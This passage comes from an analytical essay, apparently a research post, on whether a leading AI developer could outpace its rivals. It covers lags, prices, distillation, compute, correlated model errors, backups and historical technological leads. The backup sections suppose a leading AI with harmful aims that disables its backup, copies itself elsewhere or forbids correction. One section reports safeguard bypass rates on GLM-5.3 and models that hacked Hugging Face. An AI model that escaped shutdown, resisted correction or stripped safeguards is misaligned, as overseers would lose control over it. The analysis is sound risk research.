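where each delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. If the public gap is three months, the leader waits four months before release and the follower waits one, the real gap is six months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public gap is too large instead.

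Companies can deliberately delay a model's public release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks with them, and gave it only to selected defenders. A company that uses AI to improve AI would use its best private model, so the gap between companies' private models matters most for recursive self-improvement, and public tests track that gap only loosely.

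### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

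The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. A task that cost $1,000 when only the best model could do it might cost about $13 a year later. Estimates vary with the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of between about 3-fold and 1,000-fold a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that some of the fall may come from AI companies selling at a loss.

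This may not help followers. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that it makes open-weight models less of a threat to the leading companies, because their own models also become cheaper at every level of performance. This is a good argument about competition for customers, but it matters less for misuse. A criminal whom a leading company refuses to serve doesn't benefit from its lower prices but does benefit from a cheap model that anyone can run.

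Falling prices also make abilities hard to take back. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. Once an ability reaches such models, a government that wanted to restrict it would have to deal with everyone who owned such a card, not just a few data centres.

### Distillation

A follower can save much of the cost of research by distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

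American developers, including OpenAI, have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. It is unclear how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. Scores alone can't show this, because a distilled model and an independently trained one can score the same.

How followers keep up matters for the leader-only view. If they rely mainly on distillation, they need access to the leader's best models, and the leader could widen the gap by keeping those models private. It would then lose the income from selling access to them, the trade-off in Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy. Secrecy would help the leader much less if followers rely mainly on their own research. Distillation alone is also unlikely to put a follower ahead, because it works by imitating a stronger model.

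### Computing power

The United States leads by much more in hardware than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

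A sevenfold advantage in hardware has so far given a lead of months, partly because a follower needs less computing power to match a level that someone else has already reached. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on the general index, and Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 148. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the reduction could come from better algorithms, better data, distillation or a combination. But a reduction like this is what one would expect if copying is much easier than discovery, as Davidson argued.

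Computing power may matter more once AI does most AI research, because it determines how many copies of a model can work and how many experiments they can run. It also determines the total number of AIs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. A leader with seven times the hardware could run seven times as many copies of the same model, or an equal number of copies of a model that needs seven times as much computing power. Chip restrictions can help preserve that advantage, but some chips get through. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

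### Two companies and one discovery

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies reported them to the US government.

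A company far ahead of the others might have been the only one able to make such a discovery. Two companies made one within months of each other, which suggests that their private models are close in ability, something public scores can't show, but this is only one case. The companies have withheld the exact dates, so the interval could be days or several months, and they don't claim in their statement to have found the same weaknesses. The second company may also have known where to look. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on two other algorithms. These attacks didn't threaten systems in use, but they showed competitors that the approach worked.

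A gap of even a few weeks could have mattered if the first company had wanted to exploit its discovery. A company able to read its rivals' encrypted messages might have stolen their research before they could respond. Instead, both companies went to the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. The outcome also depended on everyone else who relies on the old cryptography, because they have to move to the new standards too. The companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. They also expect competition, and noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

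### Which models people use

Weaker models could do most of the world's AI work even if the best model is well ahead. Developers publish much less about who uses which model than testers publish about scores, and the most capable models' share depends heavily on what one counts, such as tasks or spending. According to AISI, on security tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If customers sent 90% of such tasks to the cheaper model, it would account for about 17% of the spending.

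Customers have reasons to use both closed and open-weight models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, observes that many people still pay for the most capable model, even though a task becomes far cheaper once an open-weight model can do it. By then the best closed models can usually do something more valuable, so open-weight models keep having to catch up. *My bets on open models* forecasts that open-weight models will gain a larger share of repetitive automated work, such as routine business processes.

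Mozilla's comparison suggests that either an open-weight or a closed model can currently do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while tasks of 8 to 12 hours require a closed model. Open-weight models can do these longer tasks about four months after closed models can. This division resembles the niches in the ecological models, except that the boundary keeps moving. A follower can survive on short tasks as long as it stays cheaper, even though it never leads.

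Doing a large share of ordinary work would give followers income and experience, which could help them keep competing, but it would give them much less influence over a contest decided by the hardest tasks.

### Harm from systems behind the frontier

AI systems that aren't the best can still do damage. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, originally built for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

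The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. They succeeded mainly against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. So followers are already changing outcomes in a small way, by making old kinds of harm more common. However, some of the attackers may have been using leading models through resellers, and the NCSC's account doesn't separate their attacks from those that used followers' models.

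In tests, open-weight models can now create working attacks as well as repeat old ones. After developers publish a fix for a software flaw, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, then target users who haven't installed the fix. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser and produced a working attack on each for about $1,000. At the average rate of price decline, the same work would cost less than $100 a year later.

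*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the leader, tried to use its head start. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its refusals through further training.

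This episode is probably the best recent example of how much a lead of a few months matters. Anthropic decided who would have the ability first, and its choice made a lot of software safer, but it couldn't control whether others would get the ability or what protections they would build in.

Containment depends on the least careful developer, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, and that developer can be a leading one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

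None of these incidents decided anything about the long-run future. They show that a leader without control can't yet prevent harm by weaker systems, but not that such harm would continue if a leader had a decisive advantage and wanted to stop it. How serious the harm becomes will depend partly on whether defenders use the months before an ability spreads. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, and it was four to seven months in AISI's July figures.

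### If progress becomes much faster

If AI's doubling time fell, followers would have to shorten their lag to stay as close in ability as they are now. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which means closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as followers can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag didn't change, that ratio would rise to about 21. To keep it at 1.74, followers would have to cut their lag to about 24 days.

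Followers might keep up if their own AI sped up copying as much as the leader's AI sped up invention. The evidence so far is mixed. Followers stayed roughly the same number of months behind through this year's jump in cyber ability, so they sped up too, but their lag didn't shrink in proportion. Some parts of catching up may also be hard to speed up, such as buying chips, training a large model and testing it before release. In Raschka's data, open-weight developers publish major models weeks or months apart. With monthly doubling, a developer that waited three months between releases would fall three doublings further behind before each new one.

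Lags are also short at present partly because leaders sell access to their best models, publish some of their research and lose staff to competitors. A company that expected its AI to improve itself quickly would have good reason to stop selling access and publishing. Years of short lags are therefore evidence about how far behind competitors are when leaders share a lot, and the lags could grow quite suddenly if leaders shared less.

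Outside testers might not notice a runaway lead at first. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept their next models private, Raschka's lag would fall to zero as soon as an open-weight model scored more than 368, even if the real gap was growing. To detect it, testers would need access to the models companies use internally and would need to know when each company first had them.

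## Evidence on diversity and backups

A leading system far ahead of all the others can still make a serious mistake or turn out to have harmful aims. On the leader-only view, nobody could then correct the problem. A good backup could, but it would have to work in the situations where the leader fails, and the leader must not be able to disable it.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose three systems each fail at a task 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But perhaps half of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as an error in their common training data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this case. If a shared cause makes every system fail with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α, the chance that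 all *m* systems fail is

π + (1 − π)α^*m*.

Here π is 0.15, and α has to be about 0.18 to keep each system's failure rate at 30%.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15% |

After the third system, adding more barely helps, because none of them protects against the shared cause.

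A leader that can interfere with its backup has a similar effect. If a leader and one backup each fail 30% of the time independently, both fail 9% of the time. If half of the leader's failures also disable the backup, for example because the leader deletes it or persuades the backup's owners to shut it down, the figure rises to about 20%.

More systems also bring more chances of harm. If each of 50 systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Similarity between the systems lowers this to about 23% if half of each system's risk comes from one shared cause, and to 1% if all of it does (although 50 systems failing at once might be much worse than one). Variety therefore helps when one working system is enough to prevent a disaster, but hurts when one bad system is enough to cause one. Which case applies depends partly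 on the balance between attack and defence.

### How often rival models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Still, more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

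Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. This trend makes backups less reliable, because the followers closest to the leader are the only ones that could take over its hardest work and are also the most likely to share its blind spots.

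Models may also be lenient supervisors of similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same test.

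How much is a second, third or ninth opinion worth, then? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel is worth

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/*r*, or 2.6. On 319 items the nine models all agreed, and they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

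Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. The comparison is biased in their favor, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

The formula also allows a rough comparison with other studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by three rival models on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models' rough estimates of quantities. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares errors on 62 tasks. Claude and Google's Gemini did better on those tasks than eight other models.

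| Task | Error correlation | Most independent opinions available (1/*r*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 8.3 | *Response drift* |
| Multiple-choice science | 0.25 | 4.0 | Chen |
| Programming problems | 0.27 | 3.7 | Chen |
| Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 | Kohli |
| Mathematics | 0.53 | 1.9 | Chen |
| Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |
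| Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
| 62 tasks, the other eight models | 0.90 | 1.1 | *Response drift* |

On most of these tasks, all the rival models together are equivalent to between one and four independent ones. The first row is an exception and goes against the trend for better models to be more alike, but it covers only one pair. For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would allow between 3 and 10 independent opinions.

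Correlations between pairs of systems also don't determine how often all of them fail at once, the number that matters most for a backup. If three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent systems would, all three might fail together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

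Question format made a large difference. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on ten of them. In a real emergency, nobody supplies a list of possible answers, so multiple-choice tests probably make rival models look like better backups than they are.

All of these studies measure wrong answers, and some used models that are now well behind the frontier. A backup is also supposed to protect against a leading system with harmful aims. Two models that make the same mistakes in mathematics won't necessarily both act against their operators, though they might if their developers share the training methods that produce harmful aims.

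### Choosing a different supplier

An operator could try to avoid shared errors by buying its second system from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. In one version, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly.

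The reason is that correlation is only part of the calculation. If the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering both models' acceptance rate to 15% reduces joint errors to 6.8%. A more accurate backup can therefore be a better choice than one that differs more from the first model.

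Two other studies point the same way. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models in groups chosen to be diverse gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models in other groups of equal ability, but the difference could be due to chance.

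Operators can look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted the same false claim. This method misses cases where both models confidently accept only the false claim, so finding no shared errors is weak evidence that there are none. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign. Letting the models see one another's answers first would make agreement even less informative, since agents tend to follow the majority.

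When organizations use AI systems from different suppliers, a person rejected by one system may be accepted by another. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so even perfect rankings would have excluded people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm makes exclusion from every opportunity more likely, and they warn against deciding the question by analogy with the failure of a single crop.

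### Whether different models have different ideas

When the leading system is stuck, a backup is useful only if it tries something else. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored pairs of responses for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. For 79% of requests, responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

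Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs of answers are a poor baseline because they respond to different requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if the ideas differ, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. But nobody had collected human answers to the same requests, so it isn't clear how much more repetitive the models are than people.

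In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models compared time to a river. The rest compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and dozens of other things, so the models could produce different ideas, and changing the instructions reliably produced more variety. The owner of the leading system can easily change its instructions too, and might get much of the benefit of variety from that system alone, without any followers.

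### The case for varied groups of AI systems

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from one superintelligence. They reason that varied groups search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and can have some members take risks while others stay careful. If they are right, discovery depends on more than the leading AI system, even if who holds power depends only on that system.

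For decades, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published evidence that it was correct. If researchers' views had been more uniform, they might have dropped the idea for good.

Singer and Garzino Demo also rely on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Hong and Page proved that on a hard enough problem, a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best ones tend to get stuck in the same places. Similarly, climbers looking for the highest point in thick fog will stop on the same hill if they all use the same method, while someone with another method might find a way up from there. But the theorem applies only when some member can improve on the current solution whenever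 the group is stuck, and everyone can recognise an improvement.

Groups of current AI models often don't meet the second assumption. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote selected the right answer on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In Chen's tests, a vote among three models did worse on average than the best of the three, by about ten percentage points on harder questions.

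Varied groups of models are more useful when their answers can be checked. On Chen's mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time, and at least one model was right on 94.8% of the problems. A group that could verify each answer, as a computer can verify a formal proof, would score 11 points higher than the best model. So the argument for varied groups is strong for proofs, programs and experiments, and much weaker for forecasts or questions about what people should value.

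The analogy with science has other gaps. Singer and Garzino Demo present no experiment of their own, and their cases are famous successes, which can't show how often a varied field wasted decades on bad ideas. Most of the rival scientists also had roughly similar ability. When Chen compared a varied group with repeated answers from the single best model, the varied group did better by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but only because he had chosen members of similar accuracy. A leading AI system far ahead of its followers would not meet that condition. It could also run thousands of copies and assign some to unpopular ideas.

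Copies of the leading system would share its blind spots. Singer and Garzino Demo accept this and recommend training models on different data and with different architectures. But changing the architecture may not be enough. Goel and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, might not add much diversity.

Followers could still contribute through training. Goel and colleagues took small models that researchers had prepared for particular tasks and used their answers to train larger models. This raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%, and the gain was largest where the two models' errors differed most. Part of the gain came from questions that the small model got right and a fully trained large one got wrong, which shows that a weaker system can contain knowledge that a stronger one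 lacks. But the study compared small and medium-sized models, so it doesn't show that the best model of 2026 would improve much by training on the answers of one a year older.

### Moral diversity among those in power

A group can also serve as a backup for values, in case the first person or faction to gain control has bad ones. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a few simple models to work out how many people should share power after an intelligence explosion. In these models, powerholders differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen people do.

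In the main model, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who want to use distant galaxies to do as much good as possible. Others are "rivals", who want the same galaxies for something incompatible. Most are "easygoers", who care mainly about life in and around the Milky Way and don't compete for the rest. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals divide the distant resources equally, the future achieves a fraction

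*B*/(*B* + *R*)

of its possible value. With very few powerholders, there will probably be no bodhisattva, and each extra person is another chance to get one. With many, the fraction settles at the bodhisattvas' share of the two groups.

Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value to zero. The table shows the expected value if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

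| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Almost 0% |

The last column repeats the 50-system disaster calculation with people instead of AI systems. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, partly because the other people could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

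Moral trade is another reason to spread power. Suppose each person gets 1 unit of value from spending a unit of resources on a private goal, and 0.01 from spending it on something that everyone values a little. Nobody acting alone would choose the shared goal. But if 1,000 people agree to contribute one unit each, each gives up 1 unit of value and gets 10. Everyone gains from the deal if the group is larger than 100, and Forethought guesses that for some goals the threshold could be as high as a million.

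Sharing power might also improve people's thinking about values. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers and obedient AI systems, while ten or a hundred powerholders with different views could challenge one another. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to a hundred.

Overall, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best, and suspects that the number is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who seize it. The results are extremely sensitive to guesses about how common bodhisattvas and their rivals are. Forethought's range for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each one in four, ten powerholders would be plenty. If each were one in a million, 10,000 powerholders would achieve about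 1% of the possible value instead of 43%. If one person in ten were a rival while bodhisattvas stayed at one in 10,000, no number of powerholders would bring the expected value above about 0.1%.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the numbers. Going from one ruler to a varied group helps in all of the models except where destroyers are common. But the group's values have to vary. A hundred officials from one government might have only a few value systems among them, just as nine AI judges can amount to only two distinct ones. The model also assumes that powerholders respect one another's property, and it doesn't show any benefit from followers who have different values but no power.

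### Backups in practice

Running several versions of the same program is the best-tested backup for AI, but also the most limited. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models brought less than half of the improvement that would be expected if their errors were independent. The benefit is still substantial, but the programs had no way to attack one another, so neither study tested whether a backup could survive a hostile leading system.

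*AI in Government* (prue, 2025) describes how the US Department of Defense, from the 1960s to the 1980s, required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component. This protects against the loss of a factory, but not against a flaw in a design that both factories use. Rival AI models have a similar weakness because most of them run on Nvidia's chips. A fault in the software for those chips could stop several models at once, and a leading system that found the fault first could use it against its competitors.

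People who can do the work without AI are the backup least likely to share a software flaw with an AI system. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable GPS. This shows that an organisation can recover a skill while people who remember it are still around. It doesn't show that the sailors would cope in a real outage. A hospital or power company could run a much better test by switching off its AI for a day and measuring what happened. Such a test would become harder once AI did work that no person had ever done by hand.

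Some institutions can reverse bad decisions. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. The stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades, which they could do because they kept records and had authority over the traders. A government could keep similar powers over AI systems, for example by requiring a waiting period before large transfers of money or land became final. But the trading software did nothing to prevent the cancellations, whereas an AI system might, and some decisions can't be reversed, such as releasing an open-weight model that thousands of people then download.

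Later AI systems might also correct what earlier ones got wrong. Defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find old flaws in programs, but correcting the aims of an earlier AI is much harder. If each new generation finds half of the remaining flaws, 12.5% are left after three generations. If a quarter of the flaws are invisible to every generation, because each one learned from the last, and each finds half of the remaining visible flaws, about 34% are left after three generations and the figure never falls below 25%. A leader that had locked in its values, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, could also forbid the correction.

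A backup doesn't always have to match the leading system's ability. Someone with no expertise in AI can stop a system by cutting the power to its data centre, if they notice the problem in time and the system hasn't copied itself elsewhere. For the same reason, a simple rule-based check may be more useful than another large model.

A country that loses the race to advanced AI could be a kind of backup if it stays intact while the winner runs into trouble. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that frequent AI accidents could let a more resilient runner-up overtake the winner. In his hypothetical example, the runner-up starts later but has 5% lower costs from accidents.

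How much this helps depends on how much damage the accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the leader loses 95 of that to accidents while the runner-up loses 90.25. The leader then gains 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75. Even if the runner-up starts five years late, its total gains overtake the leader's about ten years after the leader began. But if the leader loses only 20 a year to accidents, the runner-up doesn't catch up until 405 years after the leader began. Resilience can therefore reverse the order only if AI does almost as much damage as good and the leader hasn't used its head start to hold the runner-up back.

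## Historical cases of technological leads

Runners-up have overtaken technological leaders before, as the United States overtook Britain. Past leads provide some evidence on whether leaders turn an advantage into control and how long that control lasts, but they can't show how far an AI would pull ahead of its rivals.

### Britain's industrial lead

Davidson based his eightfold boost to American output on Britain's rising share of world output. Forethought's essay attributes that rise to the industrial revolution, which began in about 1760, but the underlying figures run from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates show a threefold rise, from roughly 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870.

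This difference matters for Davidson's argument because a threefold rise relative to other countries would bring the United States only to about 50% of world output, which is at the threshold for outgrowing everyone else rather than well past it.

Britain's rise looks larger in manufacturing alone. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages of world manufacturing output:

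| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share of world manufacturing grew twelvefold in 130 years but stayed below a quarter in every year shown. The lasting gap was between a group of industrial countries and everyone else. By 1900, Europe and the United States produced 86% of the world's manufactured goods, while the share of China and South Asia had fallen from 57% to 8%.

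The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that Britain's rise owed less to better machines than to an unrelated surge in the English population between 1750 and 1870, according to *Industry in the bedroom, productivity in the mills* in Times Higher Education. Other historians dispute this. If Clark is right, the British case could understate what an AI leader might do, because a company can copy an AI much faster than a country can grow its population.

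Britain barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843 to stop others from copying its methods, but many people evaded these laws. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789 and soon built working machines in Rhode Island. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was already 50% more productive per worker than British industry in 1870, and American manufacturing workers were twice as productive by the eve of the First World War. The United States also led in income per person by the early twentieth century. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes this mostly to workers leaving agriculture and to changes in services, since the relative productivity of the two countries' factories had changed much less.

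Britain's lead gave it control over weaker societies, but never over the other great powers, and Britain needed allies to defeat Napoleon. At its height, shortly after the First World War, the British Empire included about a quarter of the world's land and people. The empire outlasted the economic lead that had helped to build it. India became independent in 1947, about half a century after American manufacturing output overtook Britain's.

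Colonial history also bears on Davidson's argument that other countries could tax American-designed robots built on their territory. In the exchange under Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo replied that Europeans had built many factories, mines and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through peaceful trade, and had still ended up in charge. Davidson called the analogy "chilling", though his argument had set aside military exploitation. Having the robots on their territory would help these countries only if their governments could enforce taxes on the owners.

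The Great Divergence is historians' name for the widening gap between industrial countries and the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could cause another. The council notes that private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the European Union. It also acknowledges that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones over the last 25 years.

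The council's figures don't suggest that one country would outgrow the world. It largely sets aside AI that could do all human work, and the highest estimate it cites for more limited AI is a 45% increase in American output within ten years. Even if no other country gained anything, that would raise the American share of world output only from 25% to about 33%. (The council also uses the comparison to promote the administration's policies for American dominance in AI.)

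### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, yet it was the United States that overtook Britain. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, whether or not that country invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses in most industries. (Ding calls this spread "diffusion", but he means adoption within a country, which is closer to the deployment gap in Sytsma's model than to followers copying a leader.)

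*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of Ding's book and his reply. In the book, Ding argues that countries rise by spreading new technologies across their economies. He tests this against the more common view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, using cases from three industrial revolutions in which the two explanations predict different winners. In the late nineteenth century, Germany made the breakthroughs in chemistry, while American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and other key industries, but computers spread further through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding also statistically analyses computerisation and software-engineering skills in a larger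 group of countries.

Britain's rise is a weaker test because Britain led in textiles and steam engines as well as in the general use of machinery. The Japanese case is the most informative because the usual theory predicts a change of leader that didn't happen.

Ding thinks the decisive difference is how many ordinary engineers a country trains. Mechanics' institutes in Britain gave evening lectures, and universities in the United States later created computer science degrees. On this basis, he expects the United States to be better placed than China to use AI widely.

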